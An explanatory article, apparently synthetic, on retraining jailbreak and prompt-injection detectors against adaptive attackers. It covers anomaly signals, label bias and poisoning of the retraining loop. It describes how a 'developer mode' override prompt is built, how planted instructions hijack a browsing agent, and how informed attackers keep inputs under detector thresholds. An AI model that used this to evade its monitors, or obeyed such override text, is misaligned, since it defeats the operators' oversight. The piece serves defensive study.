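# Retraining detectors and deployed models on signs of abnormal behaviour, against attackers who adapt

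## What is retrained, on what, and the five assumptions behind it

People attack deployed AI systems by slipping spam past mail filters, disguising malware from antivirus software, and writing prompts that get chatbots to answer questions their makers want them to refuse. One defence is to monitor the system for abnormal behaviour, collect the cases this finds, and use them to retrain either the system itself or a separate program that guards it.

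The contest between attackers and defenders began before chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces attacks on machine-learned spam filters to 2004 and the optimisation methods that fool neural networks to 2013. For language models, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers stop waiting for a perfect defence and learn to block whole classes of attack after seeing a handful of examples. The AI company Anthropic made this approach part of its safeguards the following year.

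### A chatbot and its guard

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public. The *deployed model* is the large language model that writes the answers, and the company has trained it to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. A *detector*, a smaller model placed in front of it, reads each prompt and scores it between 0 and 1. The system blocks the prompt if the score is above some threshold, say 0.8. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement and assumes that the defender can change only the detector.

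Suppose a user pastes text from a web forum into a chatbot. The text tells the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and act as a version of itself with "developer mode" switched on, and ends with a blank for any question. Piet and colleagues write such a prompt as *x = e ‖ p*, where *e* is the exploit and *p* is the payload, the harmful question joined to it. Thousands of people can reuse the same exploit with their own questions.

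Suppose the detector misses it and the chatbot answers. The company then needs a *divergence signal*, a measured departure from what is normal for the system, to show that something went wrong. The signal could be the answer itself, since a model that normally refuses has just given detailed instructions for a weapon. It could also be an odd pattern in the model's internal activations, or one account sending four hundred nearly identical prompts in an hour. The signal can be slow and noisy, as long as it catches some of what the detector misses. Piet and colleagues considered using their detector's own output to pick out suspicious traffic but decided against it, because that would never find the attacks the detector had missed.

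From there the company runs a *retraining loop* of five steps:

1. **Flag.** A monitor marks the conversation as suspicious.
2. **Label.** A human reviewer or another model decides whether it was an attack. In *self-labelling* the company skips the reviewer and takes the detector's own verdict as the label.
3. **Retrain.** The company trains a new version on the labelled attack, with harmless prompts mixed in so that the detector does not end up blocking everything. Peng and colleagues add a step they call proliferation, in which a language model reads one observed jailbreak and writes many more in the same style for other harmful requests.
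4. **Test.** The new version has to pass a *release gate*, for instance that it blocks the new attack and no more harmless prompts than the old version did.
5. **Release.** The new version replaces the old one, and the monitor goes back to looking for whatever now gets through.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working version, built to keep people from getting help with biological weapons. Detectors check both the prompts and the answers of the deployed model, Claude Opus 4. Slower monitors review the traffic afterwards, outside researchers earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and hired firms search forums and black markets for more. When a jailbreak is found, Anthropic can generate variants of it and retrain the detectors on them, which it aims to do within days to weeks.

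The same loop can retrain the deployed model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this for an agent that reads web pages and clicks through them on a user's behalf. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants instructions in a page or an email so that the agent obeys them as if they came from the user. OpenAI built an automated attacker to find such injections, trained the agent to ignore the ones that worked, and shipped the new version to all Atlas users. It also says it can feed techniques seen in real attacks into the same process.

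### Attacks and error rates

An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. For example, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a language model give answers it was trained to refuse, like the developer-mode text above. *Adversarial training* means generating attacks against the current model and training it on them with the correct answers attached, so the stickered sign goes into the training set with the label "stop". Peng and colleagues point out that developers often do this before release, but their own method starts from attacks that turn up in use. OpenAI's loop does some of both.

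Two numbers measure how good a detector is. The *true positive rate* is the share of attacks it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Suppose a million prompts arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. A detector that flags 950 of the jailbreaks has a true positive rate of 95%. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, and fewer than one flag in eleven is a real attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the false alarms fall to 999 and nearly half the flags are real. Researchers therefore care a lot about tenths of a percent, since each false alarm turns away an honest user and often creates a case that somebody has to read.

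The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve their aim. To succeed, a prompt has to get past the detector and work on the deployed model. If the detector stops 95% of attempts and 60% of the rest work, the attack success rate is 3%. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts still have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person whose first ten prompts fail will write the eleventh differently.

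### Why anyone retrains

A detector learns from the attacks that existed on the day of its training. After that the inputs move. *Drift* is any such change over time, whether or not an attacker causes it: students bring essay questions in exam season, and a new jailbreak goes round a forum. Piet and colleagues define it precisely. The distribution of prompts, *p(x)*, may change, and so may the proportion of attacks, *p(y)*, where *y* is 1 for a malicious prompt and 0 for a harmless one. What stays fixed is *p(y | x)*, the correct label for a given prompt. Old labels therefore stay valid and the company can keep adding to its training set. (If the company changes its mind about what it forbids, this breaks, and someone has to label the old data again.)

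A detector trained only once gets worse under drift, and Piet and colleagues measured this decline over nine months of chatbot prompts. They favour updating the detector instead of the deployed model, mainly because retraining a frontier language model is slow and expensive. As a result, its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. They can retrain their detector, a fine-tuned model with three billion parameters, every week.

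The alternative to retraining would be a defence that never needs an update, and Peng and colleagues doubt that one is coming soon. They note that attackers have publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences for language models within hours of release, and that a decade of work on defending image classifiers brought little progress. Vassilev and colleagues warn that separate detectors can also be attacked, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Shared failures seem most likely when the detector is itself a language model.

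### Three attackers

Whether retraining works depends a great deal on who is on the other side.

The *fixed-method attacker* sticks to one technique. This is the user who pastes in a prompt from a forum and, when it fails, gives up or tries another forum prompt. Piet and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who is unaware of the detector or at least does not write prompts to evade it. Drift can still happen, because people who copy popular methods will, as a group, change methods when different ones become popular.

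The *informed attacker* knows the defence and optimises the attack against it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on a three-layer defence for systems that fetch documents before they answer, defines an adaptive attacker this way, following earlier work by Carlini and colleagues. How much the attacker knows varies between papers. In *TriShieldRAG* the attacker knows only that the first layer looks for the user's question copied word for word, and so leaves the copy out. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) the attacker knows much more, including the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Granting the attacker this much knowledge follows an old security principle that a defence should hold even when the enemy knows how it works.

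The *responsive attacker* watches each update and changes method in reply. This attacker needs no knowledge of the design, because trial and error is enough, given time. Friendly testers work the same way. OpenAI's account of biosecurity tests with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes rounds in which the institute's team probed the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team probed again. Papers often use "adaptive" for both the informed and the responsive attacker, but a detector can withstand an informed attacker who gets one attempt at a frozen version and still fail against someone who comes back after every release.

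What an attacker can see is a separate matter from how the attacker behaves. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **The verdict only.** The attacker learns that the system blocked a prompt or let it through, and can search for the edge between the two by changing the prompt a little at a time.
- **A score.** If the system returns 0.83 and then, after a small edit, 0.79, the attacker knows that the edit helped before anything has got through. Some attacks use many such scores to estimate which direction of change works best.
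- **The weights.** The attacker can compute that direction exactly, on a private copy, without sending the company a single suspicious prompt.

A fixed-method attacker sees the verdict and makes little use of it. Informed attackers may have any of the three levels of access. If the detector is built on a freely downloadable model, they may have the original weights and lack only the company's later training. A responsive attacker usually sees only verdicts, but sees many of them over time. If a prompt works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the attacker can tell roughly what the update covered. Companies can hide scores and limit the number of queries, though this makes the system somewhat less useful to legitimate users. Neither measure stops an attacker from training a substitute model and then trying whatever works on it against the real system.

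### The argument in five premises

The case for retraining on signs of abnormal behaviour needs all of the following to be true, at least roughly.

1. *Attacks produce a measurable divergence.* If they do not, the loop never starts, and the operator sees nothing wrong.
2. *Someone can label the flagged inputs correctly at bearable cost.* If not, the new version learns the labellers' mistakes, or the flags pile up unread.
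3. *Training on observed attacks also stops their variants.* If not, each update blocks only a prompt that the attacker has already finished with.
4. *The update arrives before the attack has done much harm and before the attacker has moved on.* If not, the company repairs a hole that nobody needs any more.
5. *The attacker cannot control what the system learns.* If the attacker can, the loop itself becomes a way to teach the detector to let an attack through.

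The fixed-method attacker mainly challenges assumptions 1 and 2. An informed attacker challenges assumptions 1 and 3 by making the attack look ordinary or by changing the one feature the detector relies on. A responsive attacker challenges assumption 4 with every new release, and also assumption 5 once it becomes clear that the defender trains on user traffic.

Premise 1 faces a theoretical objection. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. They add that an adversarial example need not be an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the model's training data, so a search for strange inputs can miss it. Peng and colleagues take an easier case, assuming that the defender can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, when there is time for a slower, more resource-intensive check or a human reader.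 That assumption looks reasonable when a chatbot has just explained how to make a nerve agent, but it is less obviously safe when the harmful answer looks like ordinary chemistry homework.

Volume is the main problem for premise 2. Piet and colleagues reject weekly human labelling as too expensive at scale, so they use self-labelling, which works only while new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. Whether premise 3 holds depends on how much a variant can differ from earlier attacks. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, the defender first sees harmful requests written in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes, and then faces requests in Morse code.

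Premise 4 depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful output can directly cause great damage. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the misuse it is mainly concerned with would be slower, because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which leaves time to notice and respond. Anthropic is not certain of this, since a short exchange might yield a plan that the person then carries out alone. Agents that act for their users leave far less time to respond. In OpenAI's demonstration, a planted email makes the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, which a later update cannot undo.

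As for premise 5, anyone who can send the chatbot a prompt can add to its detector's future training data, so an attacker may try *poisoning*, which means adding data to change what the detector learns.

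## Signals of divergence from normal behaviour

Premise 1 is that attacks produce a measurable divergence from normal use. To detect it, an operator chooses something to measure, collects harmless examples to learn which values are normal, and writes a rule that scores each new input. The operator then sets a threshold based on the false alarm rate they can tolerate. If that rate is 1% of harmless inputs, they set the threshold so that 99% of the harmless examples score below it. The operator can measure the features of one input, the gap between two outputs, the activity inside a model, or a whole stream of traffic.

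### Distance from normal data

Take a single input and a few numbers that describe it. For a prompt, these features might be its length and its share of unusual characters. In practice they are more often hundreds or thousands of numbers from inside a neural network. From normal data the operator computes the mean of the features, *μ*, and their covariance matrix, *Σ*, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* of a new input *x* is then

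*D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*

The inverse covariance in the middle scales each offset relative to how much normal inputs vary in that direction. An offset of 3 is large for a feature that is rarely more than 1 from its mean, but small for one that is often 50 away.

Suppose two features are independent and each has a variance of 1. *D²* is then the sum of the squared offsets, and if the features follow a normal distribution, 99% of normal inputs score below 9.21. At that threshold, the detector flags an input offset by (3, 1), which scores 9 + 1 = 10. An almost identical input, offset by (2.8, 1), scores 7.84 + 1 = 8.84 and passes.

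The covariance matters more when features move together, as the number of words and the number of characters in a prompt do. If their correlation is 0.9, a prompt that is 2 above the mean on both scores only 4.2, because long prompts normally have a lot of both. A prompt with many words and very few characters, at an offset of (2, −2), scores 80. A detector that treated the features as independent would score both prompts 8 and let both through.

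Some systems use a similar score to decide when to retrain. For example, AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail for language models, updates when it detects out-of-distribution prompts.

### Disagreement between outputs

An operator can also check whether two answers that should match disagree. The answers can come from two models, or from one model given an input and a cleaned copy of it, such as a slightly blurred image. A photograph of a stop sign is still recognisable after slight blurring, but an adversarial example often stops working because it depends on exact pixel values that blurring changes.

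If the outputs are probabilities, the usual measure of the gap is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

*D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)*

Here *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The divergence is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical. Suppose a classifier gives "stop sign" and "speed limit" probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the original image and (0.5, 0.5) for the blurred one. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives about 0.51, so the operator has to use the same order every time. Whether 0.37 is alarming depends on how much blurring normally shifts the answers for harmless images.

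Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this kind of signal on image classifiers. After blurring, 80% of the adversarial images that had only just fooled the classifier no longer fooled it. Carlini and Wagner also tested a method that runs the same network many times, with random units switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. It detected 75% of attacks on handwritten digits and 95% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. These attacks took no account of the detector. NNoculation, a defence for image classifiers with hidden triggers, uses the two-model version and collects inputs on which the models disagree.

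### Unusual internal activations

A language model computes its answer in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An operator can record the activations for normal prompts and apply the Mahalanobis distance directly to them.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is more ambitious. It aims to flag outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason, even if the output itself looks fine. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras around a vault will show. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so a useful detector has to pick up the difference in how the model arrived at it.

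EleutherAI, another research group, tested such detectors on language models it had fine-tuned to be "quirky". These models answered as well as they could when a prompt mentioned a name from one set (Alice and similar), but used a fixed, unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned a name from another set (Bob and similar). The detectors learned what was normal from easy Alice questions only, then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with names that were not in their training data.

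The mechanistic methods used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if some of its internal activations were replaced, for example with an average value. A variant called probe shift compares this change with the effect on a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its intermediate activations. The baseline used only the activations themselves.

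EleutherAI scored the methods by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best averages for a model called Mistral 7B were:

| What the detector measured | Scoring inputs one at a time | Scoring a whole batch together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain activations | 0.871 | 0.936 |
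| Attribution patching | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| Probe shift | 0.853 | 0.864 |

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the new methods consistently beat the baselines that use only activations. Attribution patching did better on one dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, but not on the others. EleutherAI also tried a language-model version of the cleaned-copy test, which scored 0.506. For this test, they inserted a suggested answer into the question and measured how much the model's own answer changed.

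Results varied widely around the averages, with the baseline nearly perfect on some datasets and poor on others. Part of the baseline's success in earlier experiments seems to have come from recognising the name "Alice", and when the researchers used more names, detection got worse on most datasets. In repeat tests on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, every method did badly on everything except arithmetic. Llama was somewhat less quirky than Mistral, but EleutherAI still called it unambiguously quirky and concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

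The advantage of batches should help retraining. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, distinguish online detection, which has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs, from offline detection, where the operator collects cases as they arise and uses them to make the anomaly rarer in future. The offline setting is essentially the retraining loop. Offline detectors did modestly better, as expected. The researchers suggest that such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

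### Change in a stream of traffic

Some attacks can be detected only by looking at many prompts together. For example, an account that sends four hundred near-copies of a prompt in an hour is behaving abnormally, even though each prompt may look ordinary on its own.

A *two-sample test* asks whether two collections of inputs, say last month's traffic and today's, could have come from the same distribution. One such test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Given a function *k* that measures how similar two inputs are, it computes

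*MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]*

where *x* and *x′* come from the first collection and *y* and *y′* from the second. The value is large when inputs resemble others in their own collection more than they resemble those in the other one. To find out whether the gap could be chance, the operator shuffles all the inputs together, splits them at random, computes the gap again, and repeats this many times. If only one random split in a hundred gives a gap as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

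This test did poorly on adversarial images. When Carlini and Wagner gave it a set of 100, it found no significant difference from natural images. On the colour photographs, it found none even with a set of 10,000, apparently because each adversarial image differs so little from its original.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, ask whether a run of jailbreak prompts comes from a method the defender already knows. Their detector, Persist-3, works in four steps.

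1. **Score each prompt against each known method.** The score is a squared Mahalanobis distance, computed on the deployed model's internal activations after reducing them to at most 32 numbers.
2. **Turn the score into a p-value.** For known method *k*, the detector compares the new prompt with *n* stored prompts made by that method: *pₖ = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far out) / (n + 1)*. With 199 stored prompts, of which one is as far out as the new one, *pₖ* is 2/200 = 0.01.
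3. **Average over the last ten prompts.** The detector averages −ln *pₖ*, which is about 4.6 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.7 for a p-value of 0.5. It does this separately for each known method and keeps the smallest average, which belongs to the method that fits best.
4. **Wait for three in a row.** It raises an alarm only if the smallest average stays above the threshold for three consecutive prompts.

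The third step keeps the detector from raising an alarm when an attacker switches from one known method to another. Prompts made by a known method A look unusual compared with those from method B, but they still fit A, so the smallest average stays low. The switch carries a small risk of a false alarm, because for a few prompts neither method fits the whole window. The p-values are *conformal*, which means they come from ranking a new case among stored ones and don't require the scores to follow any particular distribution.

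Qian and colleagues left out each of eleven attack methods in turn and treated it as new. Persist-3 detected the new method in 45.8% of streams, and a version that accumulates evidence over the stream's whole history detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams made up of a single known method. On a second split of the same data, Persist-3 detected 41.4% of new methods and raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 such streams.

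The detector was more likely to miss methods closer to a known one. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known method was 0.98. Qian and colleagues prove that this approach cannot detect a new method whose p-values have the same distribution as a known one's, however long the detector runs. A detector trained on an old jailbreak might also catch a new one that closely resembles it, which would make this limit less important. But the resemblance here is in the model's activations, and the existing detector may rely on something else.

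The low false-alarm rate was measured on streams that contained only attack prompts, so a deployed system would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. The experiment doesn't show whether the alarm would go off if people started using the chatbot for something new and harmless.

### Unusual inputs are not always attacks

A high score means only that an input is unlike the reference data. Many harmless inputs are unlike it, such as a pasted error log, a poem in Welsh, or a long role-play. Some attacks look ordinary and can therefore score low.

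Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested four detectors that use a language model's internals, plus a simple one based on *perplexity* (how badly a language model predicts a text), with four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated set of tidy instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot traffic.

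The false positive rate of a detector called MTK rose to between 11.6% and 27.2% on ToxicChat, depending on the chat model, against a budget of 5%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded the budget. In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, an operator who planned for about 50,000 false alarms could get 272,000. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on an equally small sample of real traffic, so the small size of the curated set does not explain the gap.

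When Tehabsim and colleagues instead set the threshold on real traffic, the false positive rate returned to around 5%, but the higher threshold missed many attacks. With Llama-2 as the chat model, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57%. At a stricter false positive limit of 1%, no detector that uses the model's internals averaged more than 41.6%. These tests used published jailbreaks, and the attackers made no attempt to avoid the detectors.

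This was hard to see from the headline AUROC scores. On SAA, a family of attacks that adds an adversarial suffix to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-2 but detected only 11.4% of the prompts. Both numbers can be right because AUROC averages over all thresholds. If every SAA prompt scored higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless prompts would catch none of the attacks. The real data were close to this example. When the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%.

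SAA can also look ordinary to a particular detector. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples and flags prompts whose pattern of neighbours is unusual. With three of the four chat models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious examples among their near neighbours than harmless prompts did. When the researchers built a larger set of such attacks and removed the suffix but kept the harmful request, MTK's detection rate with Llama-2 rose from 11.2% to 93.5%. The perplexity detector caught every SAA prompt with three of the chat models at a 1% budget, because the suffix is hard to predict. But its average over all twelve attack families never exceeded 17.1%, because most of the others read like normal prose.

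Adding examples of a missed attack can help a detector catch that attack but make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with prompts shaped like SAA and set the threshold again. With Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and the average for the others dropped from 47.2% to between 9.5% and 13.8%, depending on the kind of SAA-shaped prompt. An operator who checked only SAA on Llama-3 would have missed these losses.

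### Attackers who stay inside the normal range

The attackers considered so far ignore the detector. The main objection to premise 1 is that an attacker who knows about the detector can look for an input that achieves their aim and still scores as normal. In the two-feature example, such an attacker would settle for (2.8, 1) instead of (3, 1).

In a classic 2017 study of image classifiers, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers. They used attackers who did not know about the detector, who knew its design but not its exact parameters, or who knew everything. No method withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The method that switches off random units held up best. To get past it, an attacker had to alter colour photographs about five times as much, but people still could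 not see the change.

One of the ten detection methods retrained the classifier with adversarial images labelled as a new "adversarial" class. On handwritten digits, the retrained classifier detected 98.5% of new attacks aimed at the original version. Carlini and Wagner then aimed the same attack algorithm at the retrained version and succeeded every time, with changes to the images only 10% larger on average than against the original. Keeping the parameters secret barely helped, because attacks built against a substitute classifier trained on separate data worked on the real one 98% of the time.

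Some attacks score as normal even when they aren't designed to evade the detector. One detector estimated how typical an image's internal features were for its apparent class. On the colour photographs, the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

These were small image classifiers, and the field has advanced since 2017. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports a similar result for industrial machine maintenance. A model reads a window of recent sensor data and predicts how many operating cycles a machine has left. An attacker who can alter the readings slightly wants to make a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance. With no defence, one fixed alteration did this on 70.2% of the windows from healthy engines.

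A Mahalanobis detector on the sensor data stopped that attack, catching every altered window and sending only 1.9% of clean ones to a human. When the attacker knew the detector's threshold, however, the attack succeeded on 50.4% of healthy windows. The attacker evaded the detector on every window tried, and half of the undetected alterations shifted the prediction by more than 54 cycles. Against a version of the predictor hardened by adversarial training, the fixed attack succeeded 3.7% of the time, but an attack built against that version succeeded 48.5% of the time.

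Arunkumar and colleagues argue that the threshold is set on a score with no physical meaning, so nothing limits how much damage an attacker can do while staying below it. Their own monitor relies on the fact that a machine's remaining life never increases, and decreases by at most one cycle with each cycle of operation. It compares each prediction with the machine's recent history. The attacker who knew this monitor's threshold succeeded on only 4.6% of healthy windows. But an attacker who persisted long enough could shift the history used for comparison, and regained most of the success the monitor had prevented.

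It is unclear how far this result applies to chatbots. The informed attacker in this experiment knew the threshold and could optimise against the detector directly, whereas someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only the detector's verdicts. But chatbots have no equivalent of the rule that engines only get older, and their detectors mostly use learned scores, the kind of signal that failed in this experiment.

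### Attacks that never reach the training set

A missed attack does more damage than the single harmful answer it produces if flagged cases are the only source of new training data. The missed attack adds nothing to that data, so the next version of the detector will probably miss it too.

Retraining data taken from flagged prompts can become lopsided. In *Beyond AUROC*, with Llama-3 and a 5% budget, MTK detected 95.6% of prompts from the AutoDAN family and 0.2% of SAA prompts. If a chatbot received 500 of each every day, the company running it would flag about 3,346 AutoDAN prompts and 7 SAA prompts in a week. Retraining on these would make the detector even better at AutoDAN. If the company also tested the new version on flagged attacks, the results would look excellent because the test set would contain almost no SAA prompts.

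A second signal with different weaknesses can break this circle. The perplexity detector caught every SAA prompt that MTK missed with Llama-3, so a company that ran both would have had plenty of examples to label. Piet and colleagues get a similar benefit by checking whether a suspected jailbreak makes a model answer questions it should refuse, a test that depends on the attack's effect and not on how the prompt looks. Attackers who know about both signals have a harder task, because the same prompt has to evade both and still work. If a prompt does, the company has to learn of the attack some other way, such as from an outside researcher's report.

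## What data the retraining needs

Someone has to decide which flagged inputs were attacks before the flagged traffic can be used for training. Premise 2 is that they can do this correctly and at a bearable cost. Retraining also needs several kinds of data that no monitor flags.

### What goes into one round

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail that screens the prompts and answers of its customers' chatbots. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the company has updated it since April 2026. They measure each version by its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught and the share of flags that are right into one number out of 100. Their system covers most of what a round needs:

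- Confirmed attacks. Sangfor's security team collects at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique, or of a new kind of harmful request, before a round begins. Language models expand these into about 2,000 harmful training examples.
- Recent harmless inputs, including some that look like the attacks. Sangfor generates about 2,000 of these too. Its original guardrail blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play prompts. After training with harmless role-play in the data, it blocked 1.7%.
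- Older attacks. A detector trained only on the newest attacks can lose its ability to catch earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sangfor trains each version on data from all earlier rounds. On the first new threat, jailbreaks rewritten in classical Chinese, the guardrail scored 96.7 after that threat's own round and 96.2 five rounds later.
- A trusted test set that stays out of training. The developers of *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), a vision model, also keep theirs out of threshold setting, since a threshold tuned on the test set would make the measured error rates look better than they are. When their model disagrees with an existing label, they review the example before changing anything.
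- A random sample of unflagged traffic, to find out what the detector is missing.

Sangfor's security team spends about two hours per round confirming the threat and preparing the examples. The company used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat, labelling and retraining by hand. But the two hours don't include finding the attack among the flags, which can take far longer.

### Most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

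Take the earlier example of a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. The share of flags that are right is the detector's *precision*. It depends on the share of attacks in the traffic (*π*), the true positive rate (*t*) and the false positive rate (*f*):

*precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)*

A detector that catches 95% of attacks has a precision of about 9% if its false positive rate is 1%, and about 49% if the rate is 0.1%. Catching every attack would barely raise either figure.

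At the higher false positive rate, the detector raises 10,940 flags a day, of which 950 are attacks. Reading them at a minute each takes 182 hours, a day's work for about 23 people. At the lower rate, four people could do it, and their labels would be more accurate. Suppose the reviewers recognise every real attack but mistake 2% of the harmless prompts for attacks. At the higher rate, they would add about 200 harmless prompts to the 950 real attacks, so roughly one "confirmed attack" in six would be wrong. At the lower rate, they would add only 20.

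*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports this effect in detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were. Precision also depended on the type of harmless run. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% if the harmless runs were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks.

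### Labels only for what was flagged

If reviewers look only at flagged inputs, the detector's true positive rate will appear to be 100%, however many attacks it missed. Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. If only patients with a positive screening result get a definitive test, nobody counts the sick patients the screening missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on verification bias back to 1983 and connects it to *selective labels*, as the problem is called in machine learning.

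Training on selective labels also causes problems. Theorists study this setting as *apple tasting*, because someone sorting apples finds out only about the ones they bite into. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), the learner sees the correct label only when it predicts 1, which corresponds to a flag from a detector whose operator reviews only flagged cases.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a model retrained only on labels for inputs it flagged may never correct itself. In their proof, a tenth of all inputs belong to a type that shares no features with the rest, so the model can't learn about it from labels for other inputs. Suppose the model should flag this type because its true average score is just 0.1 above the cutoff. The labels have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the first training set contains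 25 examples of this type. The model's estimate of the average then has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, and has about a 31% chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the model stops flagging this type, gets no more labels for it, and repeats the mistake indefinitely.

The proof covers simple statistical models and inputs near the cutoff. A neural detector can apply some of what it learns from one kind of attack to another, so it may recover where the simple model cannot. But Ming and colleagues found a similar failure in AdaptiveGuard, the guardrail that retrains only when a prompt's Mahalanobis distance marks it as out-of-distribution. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had reported that the guardrail recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues gave it two new kinds of harmful content phrased as ordinary requests, including misinformation about territorial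 disputes. These did not look anomalous, so AdaptiveGuard never retrained on them. It scored 18.8 on the territorial misinformation, while the latest version of Sangfor's guardrail scored 99.1. Sangfor staff took part in this comparison, so it was not independent.

Payment companies have the opposite gap in their data. They eventually learn whether a payment they allowed was fraudulent, but they never verify the ones they blocked, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out. If the payments company Stripe trained only on payments that went through, the data would contain too little fraud, and new models would "forget" how to detect it, according to a talk description published by PyData.

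Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to under-represented cases, for example by counting ten examples as a hundred. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections of this kind often fail with selective labels. Weighting cannot help with a type of attack that has no examples in the sample.

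### Checking what the detector let through

The most direct remedy is to label some of the traffic the detector did not flag. This gives every kind of attack some chance of entering the training data and also supplies ordinary harmless prompts. For payments, the equivalent is to let some suspicious transactions through at random. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat proposes doing this at Stripe, to evaluate current models correctly and to produce unbiased training data for new ones. A chatbot company can collect such data more easily, since it can review past conversations.

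Random sampling is a slow way to find rare attacks, though. In the million-prompt example, 50 missed attacks are spread among 989,060 unflagged prompts, or about one in 19,800. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these prompts a day would find an attack roughly every 20 days. If a reviewer reads 3,000 prompts and finds no attack, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than one unflagged prompt in 1,000 is an attack, which still allows for nearly 1,000 missed attacks a day.

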